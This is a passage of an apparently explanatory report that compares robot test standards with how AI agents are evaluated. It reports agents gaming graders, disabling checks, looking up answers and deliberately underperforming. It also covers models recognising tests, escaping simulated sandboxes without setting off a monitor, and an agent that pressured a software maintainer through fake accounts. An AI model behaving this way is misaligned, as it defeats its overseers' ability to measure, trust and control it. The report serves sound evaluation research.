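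Weak elicitation doesn't require dishonesty, however. In its scaffold comparison, METR read transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than its own scaffolds. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. A team that hopes for a high score has every reason to look for such errors, but a team that is relieved by a low one may stop there. Readers of the final report would see only a low score. (A model might also underperform on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

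The standard of effort also has to change, from the developer's best operator on a robot test to the most skilled and best-funded person who might plausibly misuse the model when the test is for a dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they justify their elicitation in this way. One developer promised to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training) and tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". It received only 50% on this criterion because it offered no evidence that these methods were sufficient and didn't relate them to what attackers might do.

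### Who should do the elicitation?

The developer knows its model best and can fine-tune it or switch off its refusals. Outside evaluators have more reason to look hard for a dangerous capability, but they often lack the access to do either. NAAIMES makes elicitation experiments part of the evaluator's own protocol. Even so, an independent evaluator may have to rely on the developer's word for some things, as METR did when it based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation.

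*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that third-party evaluators are valuable because they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer, but says they need the developer's permission and access to its models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses having outside evaluators work inside the company, possibly on company-managed devices and under confidentiality agreements. This arrangement would give evaluators better access but make them less separate from the developer. It could also burden them heavily, since few organisations are qualified to do the work.

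Tests of dangerous capabilities would probably work best if both the developer and an outside team tried to get the highest score they could. The developer would supply its strongest scaffold, its advice and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The outside team would then try to beat the developer's score with its own methods. Both would tune their set-ups on practice tasks and freeze them before the real test, much as robot operators practise beforehand. They would report the tokens and staff time they used, the scaffolds they tried and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. This proposal is an inference from the robot tests and the incentives described above.

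Evaluators would use the higher of the two scores. This makes a lucky run more likely to overstate the danger, but a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed capability.

Regulators could also learn from the gap between the scores. If the developer's team reached 30% and the outside team reached 50%, the developer got only 60% of the best known performance out of the system. If that share stayed low on test after test, regulators would have a reason to put less weight on the developer's own results.

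## What if the system under test can learn, recognise or exploit the test?

Two laboratories can test an agent with identical sandboxes, scaffolds and time limits, get scores within a point of each other, and both be wrong about how well it will do at work. The model's training data may have included the answers, the model may find a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task, or it may recognise the test and act differently because of it. The robot standards offer little help with these problems, because the people who wrote them seldom had to guard against a machine having information about the test that it shouldn't have.

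### When practice helps and when it spoils the test

NIST can safely encourage operators to rehearse on its apparatus. An operator who has crossed the ramps 200 times still has to cross them on the day of the test, choosing a path and correcting when a track slips. Crossing real debris takes similar skills, so the practice is useful there too.

Practice can help an agent in the same way. An agent that has learned to create an SSH key pair, the task in Harbor's tutorial, can do it in the test and at work. Training on thousands of varied bug repairs may also help a model repair bugs it hasn't seen. But a benchmark task usually involves repairing one particular bug, and the code that fixes it is of little use elsewhere. If the model saw that code in training, it may reproduce it without ever locating the fault, and a grader that only runs the repaired program can't detect this. Evaluators can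 therefore ask whether the practice would still help if the answer were different.

Contamination doesn't raise all scores equally. Suppose an agent can solve a share s of the tasks by skill and remembers the answers to a share m, scattered at random among the easy and hard ones. Then:

score = s + m × (1 − s)

If two agents both remember a quarter of the answers, one that can solve 20% of the tasks without remembering the answers will score 40%, and one that can solve 80% will score 85%. The weak agent gains 20 points and the strong one gains 5, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 45. Rerunning the benchmark won't reveal the problem, even in a second laboratory, because the agents will still remember the same answers.

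An agent with internet access can also look up answers during the test. *Background*, by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Scale AI caught models searching for the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. This kind of contamination is easier to fix than memorised answers, because a laboratory can cut the internet connection but can't make a model forget what it has learned.

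### Private, varied and fresh tasks

Evaluators can keep their tasks private, vary them from run to run, or write new ones for each round of testing. The comparison below is an inference from how these methods work, not from an experiment that tried all three.

| Tasks | Protection against remembered answers | What a second laboratory can repeat | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Good until someone leaks them | Only what the owner shares | Outsiders can't find faulty tasks |
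| Varied | Good if the answer changes too | The same variants, if it has the program that generates them | Variants may differ in difficulty |
| Freshly written | Strongest at first use | The same tasks, until they become widely known | Each new set shifts the scores |

Private tasks reduce reproducibility the most. A second laboratory can't rebuild an apparatus that it isn't allowed to see. It also can't check the graders, which matters because audits of public benchmarks have found faults in a quarter or more of the tasks. Tasks are also hard to keep private, because a laboratory testing a hosted model has to send them to the company's servers and trust the company not to train on them.

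CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests a compromise in which evaluators publish the records of a representative subset of tasks and hold back the rest. When they can't share any records, they can describe how they configured the test and looked for cheating. If an agent later did much better on the published tasks than on the hidden ones, contamination would be one possible reason, but the published tasks might also be easier.

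Varied tasks lose much less. The date-fixing specification already uses 30 variants, and NIST's assembly boards do something similar when testers place the parts at random. But variation prevents an agent from reusing a remembered answer only if it changes the correct answer, and the specification varies only folder names and example dates. The bug is the same every time, so an agent that remembered the repaired code could still use it.

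A model can also memorise a published list of variants. A laboratory could instead publish the program that generates the variants and wait until the developer has frozen the agent before drawing a seed, the number that determines which variants the program produces. It would publish the seed after the test so that any other laboratory could generate exactly the same tasks. Developers could practise on as many other variants as they liked, much as robot operators do on the ramps.

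Freshly written tasks give the best protection, because a model can't have memorised a task that didn't exist when its training ended. However, scores on different sets of tasks will vary by chance. Suppose two laboratories each write 100 new tasks of the same average difficulty, and an agent has a 50% chance of solving a typical one. Each laboratory's score will have a standard deviation of 5 points. By the same arithmetic as ASTM's reproducibility limit, the two scores could easily differ by up to 14 points, even if neither laboratory made a mistake. Running a baseline agent on both sets would help to show whether a low score came from hard tasks or a weak agent.

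Evaluators could also combine these methods. They could use public tasks for rehearsal and for checking the test bench, and score the agent on variants or new tasks that the developer sees only after the test.

### Passing without doing the task

CAISI searched the logs of its own agent evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what its designers wanted to measure and what they built, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition does not depend on intent. Taking a shortcut that nobody thought to forbid distorts the score as much as breaking a stated rule.

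Hamin and Edelman describe two ways a model can exploit a test. In solution contamination, the model gets information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without achieving the task's purpose.

| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | General description | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | Searching the internet for answers | 0.3% |
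| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | Consulting newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | Disabling checks | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Grader gaming | Crashing a server instead of exploiting the specified weakness | 4.8% |

There were too many transcripts for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three AI models reviewed each transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did. The models compared it with the intended solution and gave each suspected case a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5. The percentages are lower bounds because the models can miss cases.

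Bjarnason and colleagues put the ordinary variation between runs at about 1.5 points. The cheating rates for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified are small by comparison, but the rate for CVE-Bench exceeds that variation. The CVE-Bench rate is also an average, and some models may cheat more than others. If four models had supplied equal numbers of logs and one of them had done all the cheating, that model's score would have been about 19 points too high.

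UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, there were five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with CAISI's percentages because AISI counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. AISI says its staff review the transcripts by hand, so to the best of its knowledge no cheating went uncaught in its published results.

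It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend and suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability. But CAISI cites an experiment by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more often on impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases. The two studies used different tasks, and an agent may be more likely to cheat when it can't succeed honestly.

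It could be useful to mix a few impossible tasks into every benchmark as a routine check. Any success on them would expose a loophole, even if the laboratory didn't know beforehand what to look for. But the laboratory would need a secure sandbox. One of AISI's tasks was impossible by accident, and the model persisted until it tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems from an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

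### Faults that look like successes

ASTM counts damage to the ramps as a fault, a rule that assumes the damage is accidental and that somebody will see it. A robot gains nothing by knocking a ramp loose, and it does so in front of an administrator and several cameras.

An agent that disables a check gets a higher score for damaging the test apparatus, and the evidence may disappear when the harness deletes the sandbox.

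Robot makers can exploit a test too. A maker could fit a track that grips OSB but slips on wet grass, and nothing on the ramp form would show it. The maker would have to plan this in advance, though, and a buyer could inspect the track or ask for a test on another surface. An agent, by contrast, can find a shortcut during a run without its developer knowing.

For agents, the transcript has to do the job of the four-view video that robot testers keep. CAISI's suggested practices begin with reviewing it, and continue with closing the loopholes that the review finds:

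- Evaluators can limit internet access. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, and in cybersecurity evaluations it allows only the installation of packages and a list of approved sites.
- They can protect or restore the files that the grader relies on, and remove leftover material that gives away the solution.
- They can add checks that the agent doesn't know about. In the date-fixing task, for instance, the grader could try dates that appear nowhere in the sandbox, so a program with the expected answers written into it would fail.

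Clear rules also matter, and CAISI found its own were poor. Its Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up answers online. Its CVE-Bench instructions were too strict in forbidding models to look up any additional information about the vulnerability. Human security researchers would normally download the program's source code, and CAISI considers this reasonable for a model too. Under the new rules, models may do this but may not look up published analyses or attack code, and an attempt fails if it doesn't use the specified vulnerability.

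Unless someone enforces a rule, models that ignore it get higher scores. CAISI suggests discarding the affected attempts if violations are rare, and having an AI judge mark them as failures if violations are common. As with infrastructure errors, the choice affects the score. An agent that passed 60 of 100 attempts, five of them by cheating, would score 55% if those five were counted as failures and 58% if they were discarded. Counting them as failures is closer to the robot standards and gives developers a reason to train agents not to cheat.

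CAISI also wants each benchmark to specify what agents may use and which rules apply. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the others had published. Robot testers get these conditions from the standard itself.

CAISI's reviewers worked better when they had the intended solutions, but a published solution may end up in the next model's training data. CAISI suggests that benchmark authors could share solutions only on request.

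#### How far can transcripts be trusted?

Asking the agent whether it cheated can't replace reading the transcript. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat when asked, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence. It often omitted the shortcut, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

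Reviewers may find this harder in future. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

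In a separate experiment, models tried to get out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version had its safeguards off but still refused to try in 64% of its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

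A later review can't undo all damage. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test with open internet access, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs live.

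### How often do models recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

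Other published figures are much lower, mainly because they measure something else. The online essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results Anthropic reported for its own audits. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and had another model score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice.

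| Model | Share of transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a figure of about 29% for the share of transcripts in which the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test. This figure and the 96% figure do not show that awareness rose from 29% to 96% within a year, because a model can consider a possibility and reject it, and some tests are more obvious than others. The four figures in the table are on the same scale, and they suggest a modest increase.

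None of them shows how much the models' behaviour changed. Anthropic's scores count choices that awareness seems to have influenced, but cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

### Why a repeatable score can mislead

Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 2% of runs when it recognises a test, and in 20% when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of test runs, a laboratory will measure:

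0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the 3.8% estimate is only about 0.6 points. A second laboratory with the same sandbox will get nearly the same result, so an interlaboratory study will show excellent reproducibility. But at work, where the agent sees no sign of a test, it will delete files in 20% of runs. Adding runs and laboratories will make the 3.8% estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 20%.

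Better control of the sandbox makes results easier to repeat, but it could also make the test easier for the model to recognise, for example if every run begins in the same tidy folder with the same invented company name.

Recognising a test undermines its results much more in some cases than in others. Robot operators always know that a test is under way, which does no harm when the aim is to measure a robot's best performance. Coding benchmarks are similar, because an agent that recognises SWE-bench still has to repair the bug unless it remembers the answer or finds a loophole.

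The threat is greatest when evaluators want to know what an agent will choose to do. UK AISI distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which must determine whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. It calls the second "a significantly harder scientific problem". In one set of tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research of its own accord. UK AISI found this encouraging but couldn't rule out that the models had behaved well because they were aware of the evaluation.

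### Recognition doesn't always change behaviour

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. During long tasks, the agents came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking.

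The researchers then changed what they told the agents. Saying that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating its objective changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. An agent may therefore do badly because it has misunderstood what the testers want.

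This is good evidence that awareness alone needn't distort a result. But if the agents already suspected a test, telling them they were being tested would have added little, so a null result can mean either that recognition has no effect or that the effect was there from the start.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed agents in an environment that tempted them to cheat and added an opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line had a large effect on one model and hardly any on its predecessor.

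| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also used the one wording change that had seemed most telling in earlier tests, so the size of the effect may not be typical. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most environments in peralice's benchmark, but it did cheat on an ordinary Terminal-Bench task with a weak grader. A low cheating rate in environments designed as traps may not predict the rate in ordinary ones.

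Agent evaluators could make this comparison part of the test by adding or removing a hint that the agent is in a test, much as ASTM has the developers of a test method vary the room temperature. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, reliably detecting a drop from 34% to 7% takes about 32 runs with the hint and 32 without, while a drop from 57% to 53% takes about 2,400 of each. A laboratory that saw no difference after a few dozen of each could rule out a large effect but not a small one.

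Comparing test results with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is more informative, because that behaviour is what the test is supposed to predict. But normally only the developer or a large customer has records of real use, so an outside laboratory would have to ask for them.

Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

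Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent that attacks people because it believes they aren't real could make the same mistake outside the laboratory. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised deserves less weight, since an agent that behaves well because it believes someone is watching may stop when it thinks nobody is.

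### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of ability could also spoil it by deliberately underperforming, which evaluators call sandbagging. The danger is greatest in tests where the developer may also prefer a low score. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

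NIST's reliance on expert operators does not protect against a model that holds back. Even if a developer supplied its best scaffold and an outside team worked just as hard, both would record a score that was too low, and their agreement would make the result look more trustworthy than it was.

Evaluators can sometimes detect sandbagging from the scores. On a test with four possible answers per question, a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right by guessing. If a model got 15 or fewer right out of 100, which guessing would produce only about 1% of the time, it might well know the answers and be avoiding them. But a model that aimed for 25% would escape this check. Agent tasks rarely have a guessing rate, so evaluators would have to look for weaker signs, such as an agent that fails easy tasks and passes harder ones of the same kind.

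Most of the direct evidence comes from reading models' reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, warns that competition may push developers towards designs whose reasoning people can't read. It also says that outside evaluators currently lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations of its own assessment that the company may underestimate both its models' covert capabilities and how common evaluation awareness is.

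## How are tests validated and kept current?

A test can have little to do with the job even if the agent takes it honestly and several laboratories agree on the score. A relevant test can also become too easy. Robot testers involve the robots' users from the start to keep tests relevant, and they build apparatus that they can make harder as robots improve.

### From a responder's request to a ballot

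Urban search and rescue teams in the United States gave NIST more than 100 requirements for 13 categories of robot. Every requirement needs a metric, for which users can set a target and a minimum. This leaves engineers some room for trade-offs. Responders also rank the requirements, so NIST knows what to build first.

NIST holds workshops where participants divide missions into elemental tests and decide on an apparatus, a procedure and a metric for each. They also work out how to control conditions such as lighting and moisture, and then how to vary them one at a time.

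The prototypes go to exercises at sites where responders train. NIST had hosted eight of these exercises by the time it wrote its guide. More than 120 robots ran through the tests before joining responders in training scenarios, including one on a rubble pile at Disaster City in Texas. NIST compares a good test to a measuring stick that is long enough for both the weakest and the strongest robots and separates the ones in between.

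"Validated" here means that responders and test administrators accept the apparatus as a fair version of the task. This is weaker than claiming that a high score predicts a successful mission.

The last step is a ballot of ASTM's subcommittee. In June 2011, NIST listed 36 tests for ground robots: 10 published standards, 6 at the ballot stage, 9 in validation and 11 prototypes. Most of the 27 tests that the Pentagon picked for its throwable robots can't have been standards yet, so a test can be useful well before a committee approves it.

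Throw Distance, the test with the 2.4-metre wall, was one of the prototypes. NIST built it for one buyer and immediately began validating it with the competing robots. The developers were reluctant to throw their machines at first, but they changed their designs because the robots had to survive ten or more throws in a row. NIST says the delivered robots were clearly more capable and reliable than the first ones tested, and that without this process they would almost certainly have failed at some point in the field.

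That is plausible, because throwing a robot over a test wall is close to what soldiers do with it. But the buyer never received the unimproved robots, so there is no field record of how they performed to compare against.

Agent benchmarks rarely begin with a list of users' needs. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) found systematic mismatches between the work agent developers focus on and the work people do and pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came closer by collecting projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. However, it excludes projects that involve talking to the client, and its 240 projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork.

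### What competitions contribute

NIST calls robot competitions a main driver of its process because they speed up the development of tests. One competition can produce 100 or more runs by very different robots, which makes it a good way to find weaknesses in a test apparatus.

The best known contest is RoboCup Rescue, which is held annually and typically attracts more than 30 teams. According to ASTM's *Project Report on RoboCupRescue, Nagoya, Japan* (2017), the organisers arranged more than 35 ground and aerial tests in and around a maze of 400 square metres. Robots first repeat individual tests. The better ones move on to harder combinations and sequences of tests, and the finalists search the whole maze for simulated victims.

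The local hosts in Nagoya bought the materials and built every apparatus, so the competition also tested the building instructions. It also trained test administrators from other countries, who could then run the tests at home. Building a test this way is still easier than rebuilding it from the published standard alone, because NIST's test director chairs the competition and can answer questions.

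Competitions between agents can show whether a public score carries over to new tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a contest in which 149 teams entered agents to handle industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked teams on public tasks and then on hidden ones. On the planning track, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams (1 would mean identical rankings), and average scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. On the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, too few to distinguish it from zero.

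The public planning scores took only eight different values, so many teams were tied. These ties alone would keep the hidden ranking from matching the public one exactly. The hidden tasks also came from the same competition, so they can't show how well the agents would do in a real plant.

### Do robot scores predict field performance?

NIST argues that a robot that fails the elemental tests will probably fail the mission, and that one that passes them is much more likely to succeed. The second claim is weaker because a mission combines many elements. If a mission has five steps and failures are independent, a robot that is 80% reliable at each step will complete the mission about 33% of the time (0.8^5), and one that is 95% reliable at each step will complete it about 77% of the time.

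The first claim also has exceptions, because there may be more than one way to do a job. In one NIST scenario, a robot has to get into a concrete stairwell. It can enter through a ground-floor window, through a second-level window, or through a skylight after someone throws it onto the roof. A robot that breaks when thrown fails an elemental test but can still use the ground-floor window.

NIST uses scenarios like this to bring the tests closer to a mission. In another, the robot boards a commuter bus with its operator 150 metres away and removes suspicious packages of about 5 or 10 kg from the seats, from under them and from an overhead shelf. In a third, it drives beneath nine parked trailers to find ten eye charts and ten objects such as simulated pipe bombs.

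Such complicated scenarios are hard to repeat exactly, so NIST embeds standard test apparatus in them and counts each target as a repetition. Each run then produces more data, but the targets aren't independent. If the radio link fails under the third trailer, the robot misses every target under the remaining six. Ten targets in one run are therefore weaker evidence than one target in each of ten runs.

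NIST bases its case on what missions require rather than on a measured correlation between scores and mission results. Direct evidence would come from comparing how robots with different scores perform in the field. NIST reports that the Pentagon initially bought about $32 million worth of throwable robots to support field testing in Afghanistan, and a programme like that could supply the comparison.

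### Do sandbox scores predict useful work?

There is more direct evidence for coding agents. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written repairs, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated grader. They also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers didn't know who had written each repair.

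The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so METR measured the agents against that baseline. A model with 34% of its repairs accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the grader's score, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that passed the grader. Some rejected repairs were only untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem.

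*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) helps explain this gap. It treats a score as the first step in a series of inferences that ends in a conclusion about the job. The score provides no evidence about parts of the work that the grader didn't check. Maintainers check whether code is readable, for example, which SWE-bench's tests don't do. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so maintainers might rank models differently from the grader.

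The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may have narrowed the gap. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore treats the result as a warning against taking scores literally, not as a limit on what agents can do.

Evaluators can also make the sandbox more realistic. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from donated records and gave three agents eight tasks based on real events there. In half of the runs, the agent received only the files an expert had chosen for the task, typically nine. In the other half, it could see everything an employee in its role could see, which for some roles was 775 files.

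The agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the chosen files and 68.0% with all of them. Nearly all of the difference came from agents failing to find the right documents. The ranking of the agents stayed the same, but Grok 4.6 trailed Claude Opus 5 by 7.7 points with the chosen files and by 14.2 with all of them. With only eight tasks, the size of the overall drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 15.6 points.

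Hua and Lian rebuilt the company three times, and every file matched. A realistic scenario can therefore be repeated exactly in software, which is much harder with a physical bus or a pile of rubble.

### Slow standards and fast agents

ASTM published the first edition of its continuous-ramp test, *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities* (2011), on 1 July 2011 and didn't replace it until 7 April 2020. ASTM opened the proposal for an assembly task-board test on 19 July 2023. Committee chair Adam Norton still listed that test as unfinished in *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* in October 2025, and it had no ballot in May 2026. Drafting depends partly on volunteers, and the committee has appealed for manufacturers to take part (The Robot Report, 2023).

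ASTM can move faster. The gravel test was a prototype in 2011 and is now a standard with a 2025 edition. An old edition does little harm if the test is still useful; a 15° ramp, for example, is no easier for a given robot than it was in 2011.

Agent benchmarks become outdated much faster. Mazeika and colleagues measure the share of freelance projects on which human judges rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. The best score rose more than 16-fold in 13 months.

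| Date | Best score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Some agents had one hour per project and little relevant software |
| February 2026 | 4% | Longer time limit and more software |
| July 2026 | 16.1% | Stronger scaffolds |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort |

The February figure and the details of the early set-up come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), and the July figure comes from the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Center for AI Safety says it paired the newer models with stronger scaffolds (quoted in Human Progress, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The rise therefore reflects better scaffolds and working conditions as well as better models. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 17.9% for the previous Fable model, so the score more than doubled between two releases.

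From July to November, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew about 3.7-fold. At that pace, the score would pass 90% in about eight months. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, but a committee that takes three years to reach a ballot could easily approve a test that every leading agent already passes.

### Can agent tests have a difficulty dial?

Designers build the test apparatus with room for robots to improve, so testers can follow the same procedure at harder and harder settings until they find a robot's limit. The form for the stairs test, for example, records the slope, the width, whether the treads are steel or wood, and whether they are wet.

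The result then includes the test's setting as well as the robot's success rate. If last year's robot could climb 35° stairs and this year's can climb 45° stairs, both results fit on one scale, and nobody has to retest the older robot.

This works only if each increase in the difficulty setting makes the test harder for every system without changing the ability being tested. Even robot tests don't always meet these conditions. For example, Jacoff's crates don't suit robots with tracks.

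The time a person would need is an obvious candidate for agents, but it works poorly across different kinds of work. Brand and Burnham compare three benchmarks as they stood in February 2026:

| Benchmark | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and law) | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval (tasks from 44 occupations) | 7 hours | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index (mostly visual and multimedia projects) | 29 hours | 4% |

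The seven-hour tasks had a much higher success rate than the two-hour ones, whose creators had refined them to be hard for models and surrounded them with irrelevant files. The benchmarks also score success differently, and *Work Agents* (2026) warns against comparing such scores directly. Human time may be a better measure of difficulty within a single kind of task, which is how METR uses it for its time horizons.

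Evaluators could instead add steps. In the date-fixing task, they could plant more bugs without changing the instruction or time limit. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of fixing each bug, it would fix all of them 60% of the time with 10 bugs and 8% of the time with 50. But adding bugs mostly tests consistency. An agent that always fixed easy bugs would pass no matter how many there were, yet it might still fail on one difficult bug.

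Hua and Lian's experiment suggests a third variable to adjust, the amount of irrelevant material. Adjusting it leaves the task and the grader unchanged. However, they tried only two amounts, and on one of the eight tasks the agents scored 13 points higher with all the files than with the experts' selection.

None of these ways of adjusting an agent test's difficulty is yet as dependable as making a robot's staircase steeper. Before publishing a benchmark with adjustable difficulty, its developers could run weak, average and strong agents at every setting and keep only the settings at which all of them do worse than at the previous one. This suggestion is an inference from the robot tests, and the check would need repeating when a new kind of agent appeared.

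### Why scores from different versions don't join up

If a test's difficulty can't be adjusted, maintainers have to replace tasks that become too easy. In Terminal-Bench, a task is saturated when every model in the latest generation, including the smaller ones, solves it five times out of five. Users can tell from the benchmark's three-part version number what to do with their old results.

| Change | Examples | Old results |
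|---|---|---|
| 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 | New tasks, reworded instructions, more memory | Run the agents again |
| 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | A repaired grader | Grade the saved work again |
| 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Corrected documentation, a package fixed at one version | Keep them |

The system is sensible, but pinning a package's version probably belongs in the first group if earlier runs used different versions. Regrading is also possible only if laboratories saved the files each agent left behind.

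Removing easy tasks can lower scores even though the agents haven't changed. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and its maintainers remove 10 that three hypothetical agents all solve.

| Agent | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 80 of 90, or 88.9% | −1.1 points |
| Average | 50% | 40 of 90, or 44.4% | −5.6 points |
| Weak | 20% | 10 of 90, or 11.1% | −8.9 points |

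If a new agent then scored 46%, it would look worse than the average agent, which used to score 50%, even though the new agent does better on the tasks that remain. No single correction would convert old scores into new ones, because the change in score depends on the agent.

Corrections to a benchmark can have larger effects. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a study in which one agent's score on SWE-bench fell from about 12.5% to about 4% after researchers removed successes due to leaked solutions or weak tests. Comparing the two scores as if they came from the same test would wrongly suggest that the agent got worse.

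To link scores from two versions of a test, evaluators need agents or tasks common to both. They can run several older agents on the new version, preferably a weak, an average and a strong one, as with the reference agents for checking a test bench. They can also compare agents on only the tasks that both versions share, provided nothing else has changed. That wouldn't work for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which also changed the time and memory limits.

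Terminal-Bench's rule would have required rerunning the older models under the Remote Labor Index's longer time limit. Evaluators who want to compare older and newer models under the same conditions have to do these reruns while the older models are still available.

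## What does certification add, and can it work for AI agents?

Suppose a robot climbs a staircase with wet steel treads 29 times out of 30. A bomb squad that reads this result still has to decide whether that success rate is good enough, whether the testers were competent, and whether the robot on sale matches the one they tested. People who ask for "certification" may want any of these questions answered, and different organisations answer them.

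| What the squad needs | Example | Who usually provides it |
|---|---|---|
| A test method | How to build the stairs, run the robot and count repetitions | A standards committee |
| A pass threshold | At least 80% reliability on 45° stairs | The buyer or a regulator |
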